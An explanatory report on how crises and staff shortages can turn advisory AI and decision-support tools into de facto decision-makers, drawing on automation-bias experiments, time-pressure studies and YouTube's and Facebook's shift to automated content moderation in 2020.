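# How crises change the way AI systems are used

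## When does an advisory system become the decision-maker?

A decision-support system is software that gives a score, an alert, a match or a recommendation to a person who is formally responsible for a decision. Hospitals use such systems to predict which patients will get worse, police forces use them to compare a photograph with a database of faces, and child-welfare agencies use them to rank incoming reports by risk. The systems range from large machine-learning models to simple points tallies. The nurse, detective or call worker may reject the output, and the argument for using the software in serious decisions usually depends on that person actually checking it.

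In an emergency, when patients or calls arrive faster than staff can handle them, a software score that used to be one consideration among several can end up determining the decision. People under pressure also sometimes ignore the software or switch it off. Telling which of these happened in a given hospital or police force requires a stricter definition of "deciding" than the everyday one.

### What the system does on its own

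A weather app that shows a 70% chance of rain informs its user, who decides whether to take an umbrella. A navigation app that proposes a route makes a recommendation. A phone that installs an update at 2 a.m. unless its owner taps "cancel" acts unless stopped, and a spam filter that removes a message before anyone sees it acts alone.

The *Automation* chapter (2003) of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard lists ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the system offers no assistance. At higher levels, it narrows the options to a few, then suggests one, then acts if the user approves, then gives the user "a limited time to veto" before it acts. At the highest level, it acts without human intervention. For tasks with a lot of uncertainty and risk, the standard recommends that the system go no further than suggesting a preferred option.

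A single ladder of automation doesn't show which parts of the work a system does. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) separates four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can do nearly all of one stage and none of another. For example, if a program picks 50 satellite images out of 10,000 for an analyst to examine, the analyst makes every decision about those 50 but has no say over the other 9,950.

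The bigger problem is that a level of automation describes how a system was designed, and people can start using it differently without any change to the software. If a clerk approves each recommendation two seconds after it appears, the system is still classified as "recommends", but in practice it is close to "acts unless stopped".

### A test for who decides

The useful test is whether a different output from the system would change the final outcome of the same case. For a yes/no tool, this means comparing what the responsible person would do after a "yes" with what the same person would do after a "no". If the decision changes with the output, the tool settled that case; otherwise it made no difference. The share of cases a tool settles can range from 0, where it has no effect, to 1, where it is fully the de facto decision-maker even though somebody else signs. There is no natural cut-off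 in between, and an average can mislead, since a tool might hardly matter by day and settle nearly every case on an understaffed night shift.

European law has reached a similar position. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only supplied scores and that its business partners made the decisions. In its SCHUFA judgment, CJEU (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that where a score "plays a determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself a decision under the data-protection rule on automated decisions. The court relied partly on the fact that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low. That refusal rate alone would not pass the counterfactual test, because a careful bank would also turn down most applicants with bad scores. The more relevant fact before the court was that banks drew "strongly" on the score.

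People who audit AI systems by counting how often staff agree with them make the same mistake. Suppose a triage tool sorts 1,000 patients into "urgent" and "not urgent" and gets 50 of them wrong. Nurse A ignores the tool, examines every patient and is always right, so she agrees with the tool on 950 patients. Nurse B copies the tool for 950 patients. She judges the other 50 herself and disagrees with the tool each time, but the tool was right about 48 of them.

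| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the tool | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 50 | 0 | 48 |
| Decisions that would change if every output were reversed | 0 | 950 |

An auditor who sees only the top row cannot distinguish the two nurses.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge at bail hearings saw a computed recommendation (cash bail or release without it) in some cases and not in others. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the 948 cases where it was shown and 69.9% of the 943 where it was not. Showing it therefore raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which is a much better guide to its influence than the 75.5% agreement rate. This is a net figure, so the recommendation may have changed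 more decisions than that, some towards it and some away. It also measures the effect of showing the recommendation versus hiding it, which is slightly different from the effect of changing it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) formalises the general point that the probability that a judge complies with a recommendation is only a lower bound on how often the decision and the recommendation coincide.

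### Crisis conditions and ordinary emergencies

A crisis is a period when demand exceeds the people, time or resources available to meet it. High stakes and time pressure alone don't make a crisis. An ambulance dispatcher makes fast life-and-death decisions on every shift, but on a normal shift the staffing, protocols and training fit the load. When a flood triples the calls and half the crews can't reach the depot, the dispatcher is working in a crisis, even though the software is the same.

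The distinction between a crisis and a normal shift matters because much research on "emergency AI" concerns normal shifts. That research can show that a tool helps dispatchers, but not what happens when there are too few dispatchers. Some cases are hard to classify, such as an emergency department that overflows every January. Crises also make it less clear who is responsible, because volunteers and borrowed staff join and roles change from day to day.

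### Bias, overrides and the weight of advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output, or the absence of one, without adequate checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two resulting errors. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when an officer detains someone because the software returned a false match. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because no alarm sounded. The paper illustrates how serious the consequences can be with a case that didn't involve AI. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters because people trusted the computer's figures despite substantial evidence that the figures were wrong. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting output that deserved attention.

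Automation bias concerns how a person checks a system's advice, but whether the system is the de facto decision-maker depends on outcomes, so either can occur without the other. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which trained pathologists dropped a correct assessment for wrong AI advice about 7% of the time. That rate is worrying, but it is far from making the AI the decision-maker. Conversely, a doctor whom the rules oblige to follow a score may check it thoroughly, see that it is wrong, and still have to follow it.

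Two measures recur in the evidence. The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that the responsible person rejects or changes:

override rate = outputs rejected or changed ÷ outputs the person received

Both nurses above have an override rate of 5%, so this measure, like the agreement rate, cannot distinguish them. A falling override rate could mean that staff have stopped checking or that the tool has improved. Wrong-advice acceptance, the share of incorrect outputs that a person follows, does distinguish the two nurses (0% against 96%), but measuring it requires knowing which outputs were wrong.

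For outputs that are numbers, researchers use the weight of advice, which Rosbach and colleagues trace to work by Harvey and Fischer in 1997:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a hospital planner expects 40 intensive-care patients next week, a model forecasts 80, and the planner settles on 70. The weight of advice is (70 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.75. It would be 0 if the planner had stayed at 40, 1 if the planner had adopted the model's 80, and −0.25 if the planner had moved away from the model to 30. If the planner had also started at 80, the weight would be undefined, because the formula divides by the gap between the two forecasts and that gap would be zero.

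Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of about 0.3 for advice in general and 0.54 for general practitioners using an AI estimate of cancer risk. They note that a rational person would give honest, independent advice a weight of roughly 0.5, so the doctors' 0.54 is not a sign that they handed the decision to the AI. The measure depends somewhat on how it is calculated. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports a weight of 0.44 for advice from a human expert when each participant's average counts equally, but 0.55 in a pooled estimate that gives more influence to large disagreements.

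Both approaches need to know what the person thought first. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that in yes/no decisions, nobody can infer reliance when the first decision already matches the advice. That excludes a lot of data. People and AI disagreed in only about a third of cases in the ten datasets that *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled. Laboratories record the person's first view by asking for an answer before showing the advice, as did 20 of the 22 studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed. Workplaces seldom do this, and in a crisis a tired planner may open the forecast before forming a view. Without a first estimate, the weight of advice can't be calculated in the situation where it would be most useful.

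### From crisis to changed use

There are at least five routes by which a crisis could turn advice into decision, and they call for different evidence.

- People check less. The staff are present and free to override, but each output gets a glance. To show this, one needs the same system on comparable cases before and during the crisis, with wrong-advice acceptance going up.
- The reviewers are missing. Ten reviewers who need six minutes per output have a review capacity of 100 an hour. If four fall ill and 400 outputs arrive each hour, the remaining six can examine 60 properly and let 340 through, or give all of them 54 seconds each. A log of which outputs took effect with no human involved, set beside the staffing record, would settle the matter.
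- Someone puts the tool to a new purpose. A score meant to describe how ill a patient is becomes a way of ranking patients for scarce equipment, for instance. Documents can establish the change of purpose. Whether the score then determined who got what is a separate question, which needs records of individual cases.
- An order makes the score binding. Automation bias may play no part here. The text of the order shows that staff lost their discretion on paper, but authorities also write emergency protocols that nobody ever activates, so one still needs proof that someone applied it.
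- A government relaxes legal checks, such as a prior approval or a right of appeal. No decision moves as a direct result. What goes is a chance for someone to catch a bad one, and the evidence would have to include cases that the old check would have stopped.

These changes can happen at the same time. A ministry might waive an approval, which lets a hospital use an old tool for a new purpose on wards where half the staff are off sick.

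### What would count as evidence

Three kinds of evidence are strong: a comparison of the same system before and during the crisis, a control group that faced the same crisis without the system's output, and a record of who decided each case and when. A study of a tool used in ordinary times gives a good example of how to gather such evidence. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave the workers on its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20, with a "mandatory" flag on the riskiest calls that only a supervisor could override. A technical glitch then made the software display wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores, so they could compare cases in which the glitch had, in effect, changed the output.

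The workers were still making the decisions themselves. They referred 66% of all calls with a mandatory flag for investigation, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% when the true score was higher and around 30% otherwise. Had they simply followed the displayed score, the two rates would have been similar. But the tool did influence them: for calls that deserved the mandatory flag, the investigation rate rose from 58% before deployment to 71% after, even though it barely varied with the displayed score. These two findings are somewhat hard to reconcile, and a retrospective study cannot really establish the reason.

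Reports from actual crises rarely show whether an advisory tool has become the decision-maker. Emergencies tend to start before anyone has thought to collect a baseline, and most people consider it unethical to withhold a tool at random during a disaster. Organisations report what they can count, such as alerts issued or hospitals connected, which shows that a tool was available but little else. Even a comparison of behaviour before and during a crisis can mislead, because the cases change along with the people. Suppose staff agree with a tool on 99% of obvious cases and 70% of hard ones. If half the cases are obvious, overall agreement is 84.5%. If an epidemic makes 90% of them obvious, agreement rises to 96.1% even if staff check the tool's advice as much as before. Laboratory studies have the controls that field reports lack, but 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices,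 most of whom had nothing at stake.

The Allegheny result also depended on its setting. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the workers could still hear the call and open the family's records, had learned the job before the score existed, and had time to look. In a crisis, workers usually lose that time before they lose the other advantages.

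## What experiments show about time pressure, workload and high stakes

In a laboratory, researchers can limit a person's time without changing anything else, which is impossible in a real disaster. They usually do this with an on-screen countdown. People tended to rely more on the system when time was short, but the effects were mostly small, and a few experiments found the opposite.

### Why a hurried person might lean on a system

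To check a recommendation properly, a person has to redo much of the task, such as looking at the scan, reading the file and forming a view. Accepting it takes one click. Romeo and Conti link automation bias to the "cognitive miser" hypothesis, which holds that people save mental effort where they can. They also report, from earlier reviews, that people are more likely to trust an output too much when it is hard to verify. In a rush, checking also uses up time needed for the next case.

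Skipping the check can be reasonable when time is short. Suppose a doctor is right 85% of the time with five minutes per case and 65% of the time with thirty seconds, while a tool is right 75% of the time at any speed. If she can't tell which of them is wrong when they disagree, she should follow her own judgment when she has five minutes and the tool when she has thirty seconds. So a rise in reliance under time pressure is not in itself evidence of bias.

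Some experiments found this benefit. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* reports that hurried participants in a simulated drone task depended more on an automated aid for spotting targets, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable. A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits*, reports that people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, whereas people under time pressure followed its advice and did at least as well as the aid alone. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) found a similar pattern with chatbots in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They gave 393 people conflicting documents and asked for a reasoned decision. Having a language model from the start improved the essays of people who had 10 minutes but worsened those of people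 who had 30.

Anchoring is the pull that the first piece of information exerts on later judgement. Many tools show their output as soon as the case opens, so the output becomes the anchor. Adjusting away from an anchor takes effort, and *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) explains that people who run out of time may stop adjusting too early. It cites an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) in which people with more time moved further from the AI's prediction and closer to what they knew themselves.

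People may also follow a system's advice to avoid blame, because if they override it and turn out to be wrong, they can't point to the system as an excuse. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 military cadets and officers decide on simulated drone strikes within either 15 seconds or 4. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants felt slightly less responsible on average with AI advice than without it (69 against 75), and with the shorter limit than with the longer one (71 against 73). The researchers reported that neither the AI advice nor the time limit affected how often participants attacked.

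### Twenty-eight pathology experts and a ten-second countdown

The most informative test on professionals is the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues. Of the 28 participants, 25 were pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories need this number because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour. Specialists judge it by eye, so they often disagree. Each participant assessed 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same 20 while shown an AI estimate. In both rounds, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

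Reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 2% of the time). This measure of reliance is a version of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1. A pathologist who first said 20% and then saw the AI's 60% would typically end at about 39% with no time limit and 42% with one. An earlier paper from the same group, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reports nearly identical figures (0.49 and 0.55), apparently from the same 560 assessments, so it isn't a replication.

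Some of that small rise may not be deference. The measure counts any difference between the first and final estimates as movement, and participants made the two estimates two weeks apart. People who judge the same image twice seldom give the same number, and they probably vary more when rushed. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without the AI, so they couldn't subtract this variation.

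They counted an error as automation bias when the participant's unaided estimate was on the correct side of 25% (the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing) but the AI's estimate and the participant's final estimate were both on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, the 7% mentioned earlier. In another 29, a correct AI estimate led the participant to correct a wrong one. By this measure, the AI introduced slightly more errors than it fixed, although it brought estimates closer to the truth on average. The 7% also understates how often wrong advice misled participants, since the 560 assessments include all the cases in which the AI was right.

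These errors occurred 19 times out of 280 both with and without the countdown, but they were larger with it. In those cases, the final estimate missed the truth by an average of 19.4 percentage points without the countdown and 27.8 with it.

Both can be true because the count depends only on which side of 25% an estimate falls. For example, an image might have 15% tumour cells, with a first estimate of 20% from the pathologist and an estimate of 60% from the AI. Giving the AI's figure a weight of 0.2 brings the final estimate to 28%, which already counts as an error. A weight of 0.5 brings it to 40%, which is a much bigger error but still counts as only one.

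However, the rise in reliance looks too small to explain the whole gap. In this example, moving from 0.48 to 0.54 adds 2.4 points to the error, while the observed difference was 8.4 points. Rosbach and colleagues gave only descriptive statistics here. With 19 cases on each side and standard deviations of 17 and 21 points, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points by a rough calculation, so the difference could well be due to chance. The finding on frequency is no more certain, because samples of this size could easily miss a rise from 7% to 10%.

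### Do higher stakes make people more careful?

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) found that people with more at stake gave more wrong answers when an AI's advice was wrong, although Johnson had expected them to check more carefully. He had 52 crowdworkers (people who do small online tasks for pay) diagnose a made-up disease in block-shaped creatures, first alone and then with AI recommendations, of which 12 out of 40 were wrong. One group could earn a bonus of £1.50 and read that the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50, had to reach 90% accuracy instead of 75% to be sure of keeping all of it, and read that the disease was life-threatening. The second group took longer over each case, and the difference in wrong answers was a small to medium effect (r = 0.27).

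The result is not very firm. Johnson's measure of over-reliance includes people who would have got the case wrong anyway. A narrower measure covers only cases where people started with the right answer and then received wrong advice. In those cases, the typical participant kept the right answer 42% of the time under low stakes and 33% under raised stakes, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Each participant received 12 wrong recommendations, so the difference amounts to about one decision per person at most. It is also unclear whether the raised-stakes group felt the higher stakes, because both groups gave the task the same median rating for importance, 5 out of 5.

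In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer when given wrong advice, with the odds roughly tripling for each extra standard deviation of time. That advantage disappeared when the stakes were raised. Johnson describes people in the high-stakes group as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they thought, but his estimates (odds multiplied by 3.09 and then by 0.32, which comes to about 1) fit better with the extra thinking having no effect.

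A larger experiment had less consistent results. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 crowdworkers to pick out fake hotel reviews, a task at which people score about 55% unaided. The AI advice the participants received was wrong half the time. When each mistake cost $0.80, participants in two of the three groups abandoned their own correct answers more often. A 30-second limit hurt performance most in the group that saw explanations written by ChatGPT. Those participants became worse at telling good advice from bad, rejecting less of the wrong advice and accepting less of the right advice. They also took only about 20 of the 30 seconds they had.

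Making people accountable doesn't obviously help either. In a personnel-selection experiment, *Check the box!*, the researchers told some participants they were responsible for the decision. On one main screen, these participants averaged 32 clicks, compared with 28 in the control group, but spent slightly less time there. Individuals varied so much that neither difference means much. Haduong and Smith also cite a survey of business managers by Gazit and colleagues (2023), in which responsibility made people's reliance on AI less appropriate.

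### When less time means less reliance

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had participants answer a spatial or counting problem alone, see an AI's suggestion, and then give a final answer. The researchers varied the time participants had for their first look at the problem and for weighing the suggestion. People followed the AI more when they had longer to weigh its suggestion. The effect of a shorter first look depended on the task.

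The order of events could explain much of the apparent conflict with the pathology result, if time pressure favours whichever answer comes first. Cao and colleagues' participants already had an answer when the advice arrived, and changing an answer takes some thought, so people in a hurry kept their own. The pathologists had made their own estimates two weeks earlier and had the AI's number on the screen while they worked, so the AI's number was the answer they already had.

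Swaroop and colleagues compared showing advice before and after players answered, in a game where they prescribed medicine to sick aliens. In the larger experiment, with 316 people, players who saw the advice first accepted more wrong or second-best recommendations when a timer was running (p = 0.008). Under the timer, they also accepted more of these than players who had to answer before seeing the advice. In the smaller experiment, 159 people each played both with and without a timer. Over-reliance on advice shown first rose from 51% without the timer to 56% with it, which could be chance (p = 0.13). Players who had worked with a timer kept hurrying after it was removed, which may have distorted the comparison.

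Researchers have read a luggage-screening study by Rieger and Manzey (2022), which gave people either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect an X-ray, in different but compatible ways. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely less on AI in time-critical situations, while Salatino and colleagues cite it for how often the screeners agreed with wrong recommendations. A person can often accept wrong advice and still rely on the system less when rushed. Here too, the effect of time pressure depended on when the advice came. When it came before the screeners' own inspection, halving the time hurt their performance with or without the aid. When it came afterwards, halving the time hurt only the people who had no aid. Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either case, and aided screeners mostly did worse than the system would have done alone.

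Making a judgment before seeing AI advice seems to protect people more generally from being misled. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this result from a randomised experiment with 240 trainee teachers. The researchers note that they tested a whole procedure. Those who judged first also committed to an answer and then went through a review stage, and any of these steps might have produced the effect.

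*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* fits this pattern less well. It reports more reliance under pressure, although its participants made an initial decision before the final, assisted one. The most likely explanation is that the effect depends on which part of the task is rushed. People who have barely glanced at two faces have a weak opinion and give it up easily, while people who looked properly but have only two seconds to consider the system's answer will probably keep their original opinion. No one has tested this across enough tasks to be sure.

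### Hard checks, experience and fatigue

Wrong advice does harm even without time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which found that faulty decision support in healthcare made an incorrect clinical decision 26% more likely. Lyell and Coiera attribute much of this to mental load, particularly the difficulty of verifying the output, rather than to multitasking. That would explain why *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found that neither interruptions nor more complex tasks increased such errors, since an interruption doesn't necessarily make a prescription harder to check.

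Time pressure can make automated advice harder to check. Salatino and colleagues describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024) in which people assigned unmanned vehicles to missions and could accept or reject automated advice. They caught fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. In an older experiment on planning missile strikes, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people used the automation more often when time ran short, but found no significant change in how they solved the problem. So if staff opened a tool twice as often during a crisis, that would not prove they had started letting it make decisions.

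Experience generally makes people harder to sway. In the pathology data, reliance fell by about 0.06 for each step up a four-step scale of years in the job, as much as the countdown raised it. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top would lower reliance by three times as much, though this is an extrapolation because only two participants were at the bottom. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found the same pattern for ear infections, with the AI misleading medical students most and doctors with at least 11 years' experience hardly at all.

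*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 79.7% | 19.8% |
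| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Most | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestion nearly determined the outcome for the least experienced readers. No effect in the time-pressure experiments came close to that size. A crisis might therefore do more damage by changing who uses the AI than by rushing its usual users, for instance when a hospital moves junior or borrowed staff into an unfamiliar unit. This is an inference, because Rosbach and colleagues analysed experience and the countdown separately, and their results don't show whether experienced people keep their advantage when rushed. There is also a small counterexample in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, where, among ten clinicians, those with more years in the job complied more with the AI's predictions.

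The evidence about fatigue is mostly indirect. *The role of sleep deprivation and fatigue* cites research in which 204 primary-care doctors prescribed more and more unnecessary antibiotics over three-hour sessions, and in which health workers washed their hands about 8% less often as a shift went on. Tired people would probably also check software's output less, but fatigue could just as well make them slower or less willing to use the software. The question matters in practice for the navy crews in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, who have to spend time on the water deploying and monitoring survey vehicles before they start searching the recordings for undersea threats.

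People also can't be relied on to notice the problem in themselves. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with a conversational AI. Their confidence rose and the work felt easier, even in cases where they had swapped a correct answer for an incorrect one. The pathologists also grew more confident with the AI, from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale, and higher confidence during the assisted round was associated with heavier reliance. If a hospital asks its staff after a crisis whether they kept checking, they will probably say they did.

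### How far a countdown is from an emergency

In most respects, these experiments are very far from the conditions of a real crisis. Rosbach and colleagues concede that a pathologist's time pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a clock on each one. A person facing a queue has to choose where to focus. Three minutes spent on a doubtful case leave less time for the next patient, so somebody might check a few outputs thoroughly and accept the rest with little scrutiny. A fixed limit of ten seconds per image rules out that strategy. The alien game, in which players treated as many patients as they could in 20 minutes, comes closer, but it is far shorter than a fortnight of double shifts.

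The experimental systems were also wrong unusually often, because researchers need errors to study how people respond to them. The advice was wrong 30% of the time in Johnson's experiment and 50% of the time in Haduong and Smith's. A tool that a hospital has used for years should be wrong less often. Its users would have fewer chances to be misled, but they would also trust it more when it is wrong, since, as Romeo and Conti note, high accuracy makes people less likely to check.

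Bonus payments in an experiment don't reproduce the stakes of treating a dying patient. For *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US emergency medical clinicians, who described tunnel vision and falling back on their training. Hou and colleagues connect this with an earlier simulation in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps but communicated worse and remembered less of the case. If real stress leaves rehearsed steps intact, its effect on how staff use an AI system would depend on what they had practised. For example, a team might still check the monitor before accepting an alert if it had drilled that step, but skip the check if it had drilled only accepting the alert.

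The measured effects are also small. A rise in reliance as large as the pathologists' would change the hospital planner's figure in the earlier example by only 2.4 beds. Real emergencies last longer and frighten people more than experiments do, so the true effect could be several times larger. Reliance could also fall in a real emergency, because staff can ignore the advice, while participants in these experiments had little choice but to look at it. Hou and colleagues note that emergency staff often disregard tools that are cumbersome or slow. A paramedic who finds an app too slow may leave the tablet in the bag, and an experiment that shows the advice on screen for every case can't measure that.

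## When the human reviewers are missing: content moderation in 2020

In the experiments above, a person made the final choice in every case. In March 2020, the largest social media companies began taking people out of that role. *What happened when humans stopped managing social media content* (Scott and Kayali, 2020) reports that these companies employed more than 30,000 content moderators before the pandemic. Facebook, Google and Twitter sent most of them home and announced, at almost the same time, that software would do part of their work. This is the best-documented case of a system going from advising to deciding, mainly because YouTube, which Google owns, explained the change beforehand and published figures for the quarters before and after it.

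### What the reviewers had been doing

YouTube's classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) flagged videos that might break the rules, and people then decided whether they did. YouTube (2018) argued that using machine learning led to more people reviewing content.

Human reviewers often overruled the software. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) says that reviewers cleared "millions" of machine-flagged videos each quarter. If that means only two million, compared with roughly six million removals, reviewers overruled the software about one time in four.

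A tool built for flagging can be expected to have a high override rate. Google's *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices*, from March 2020, explains that the company had deliberately set its systems to catch content that "may violate" its policies, and that the systems were not always as accurate as people. Tolerating many false alarms makes sense when a reviewer checks the flags, because each one takes only a few minutes of the reviewer's time, but without a reviewer a false alarm takes down somebody's video.

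### Removing too much or too little

Suppose software flags F items in a given period and the staff can properly review C of them. If F is larger than C, the share that nobody reviews is at least

1 − C/F

A platform that normally gets 100,000 flags a day might have just enough staff to review them all. If flags double to 200,000 and half the staff go home, the remaining staff can review only 50,000, so at least 75% of flags go unreviewed. Either change alone would have left 50% unreviewed. The share would be higher if the remaining staff also had to handle appeals.

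The formula doesn't determine what happens to the other 150,000 items. If 70% of them break the rules, removing them all takes down 45,000 videos a day that break no rules, and leaving them all up keeps 105,000 online that do. A platform can also remove only the items that the classifier scores as near-certain violations.

YouTube said it had two options. It could "dial back" the software and enforce only as much as its reduced staff could check, which would have kept accuracy high but left more violating videos online. Or it could let the software remove more, knowing that many videos would get no human review and that some of those removed would have broken no rules. It chose the second because, it said, protecting viewers came first. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, gave the same reason to the Financial Times, as Tubefilter (2020) reported. Presumably it also mattered that YouTube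 can restore a wrongly removed video on appeal but can't undo the views of a harmful one.

The company accepted lower accuracy in some policy areas, particularly violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled. The child safety removals included some videos of dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

YouTube also limited the penalties for channels whose videos were removed without human review. Normally a removal can lead to a strike, and a channel with three strikes in 90 days loses everything it has posted. In March, YouTube announced that it would issue no strikes for content removed without human review unless it had high confidence that the content broke the rules. The number of channels it closed stayed at about 2 million in both quarters, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. This is consistent with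 the strike policy having worked, though most closures are for spam and scams anyway. But YouTube also warned that some unreviewed videos might not appear in search or recommendations. The removal figures don't include videos that stayed online but became hard to find.

### Why the figures don't give an error rate

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 or 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
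| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |
| Appeals, as a share of removals | about 3% | 2.9% |
| Reinstated, as a share of removals | about 0.7% | 1.4% |

The exact appeal counts come from the BBC's *YouTube video removals doubled during lockdown*. Sources differ on the number of removals in the first quarter. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 5.6 million, which fits YouTube's statement that removals more than doubled. Tubefilter and WARC, a marketing research company, both give 6.1 million, and WARC adds that this was about two million below normal. Compared with a normal quarter of about 8 million, the rise was closer to 40% than to 100%.

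The most informative change was in appeals. Uploaders appealed about the same share of removals as before but won twice as often, which is good evidence that removals became less accurate. It doesn't show how inaccurate they were, because uploaders didn't appeal 97% of removals.

Reversals came to 1.4% of all removals, and it would be easy to take that for the error rate. It is really a minimum, and it is correct only if every removal that nobody appealed was justified. The full calculation is

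error rate = (0.029 × 0.5) + (0.971 × e)

where e is the share of mistakes among the removals that nobody appealed. If e is 5%, the overall error rate is about 6%, and if e is 20%, it is about 21%. People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so e is probably well below the 50% found among appeals. On the other hand, many people with a good case may not have bothered. An uploader who has received no strike has less reason to contest a removal, and Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views at all.

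The number of videos that reviewers used to clear suggests that the true figure was well above 1.4%. If the software had removed two million videos that reviewers would have cleared in the second quarter, those alone would have made up 18% of all removals. This is only an illustration, because YouTube still had some reviewers and may have required more certainty to remove a video than to flag it.

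The figures also don't show how often videos were removed on the classifier's output alone. Software detected 10,849,634 of the removed videos, or 95%, before any person did. The share was 97% in a much later quarter, for which Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* describes teams of people reviewing flagged videos. So a high share doesn't show whether a person made the final decision. For each video removed without review, a different output from the classifier would have left the video online. YouTube's account of the 2020 quarter says that there were "many" such videos but gives no number.

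To measure wrongful removals, YouTube would have needed people to check a random sample of the videos it removed. It already used sampling to measure the opposite error, leaving up videos that break the rules. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate*, from April 2021, explains that reviewers judge a sample of videos to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks the rules. The estimate for the last quarter of 2020 was 0.16% to 0.18%, about 70% lower than three years earlier. A platform could lower this rate by removing too many videos, including ones that break no rules.

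### Facebook's mixed results

Facebook sent its reviewers home in the same month. Tubefilter oversimplified when it contrasted the two companies, with YouTube erring towards removing too much and Facebook towards removing too little. In *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020*, Rosen (2020), then Facebook's vice-president of integrity, reported that action against hate speech on Facebook's main platform rose from 9.6 million items in the first quarter to 22.5 million in the second. Rosen attributed the rise to better detection in English and more automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian.

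Enforcement fell in some of the most sensitive areas. According to Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020), the company acted on 1.3 million Instagram items about suicide and self-injury in the first quarter, but only about 277,000 in the second. For child nudity and sexual exploitation, the number fell from about 1 million to 481,000.

Rosen explained that reviewers there judged posts, and that their judgments also helped the software find identical or nearly identical copies. If no reviewer judges a post, the software may miss many copies of it. The formula above leaves this out because it treats the number of flags as independent of the number of staff.

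The reviewers' absence can't fully explain the drop on Facebook itself. Gizmodo reported that action on suicide and self-injury content fell from 5 million items in late 2019 to 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second. Most of that drop came in the first quarter, when the reviewers were absent for only the last few weeks.

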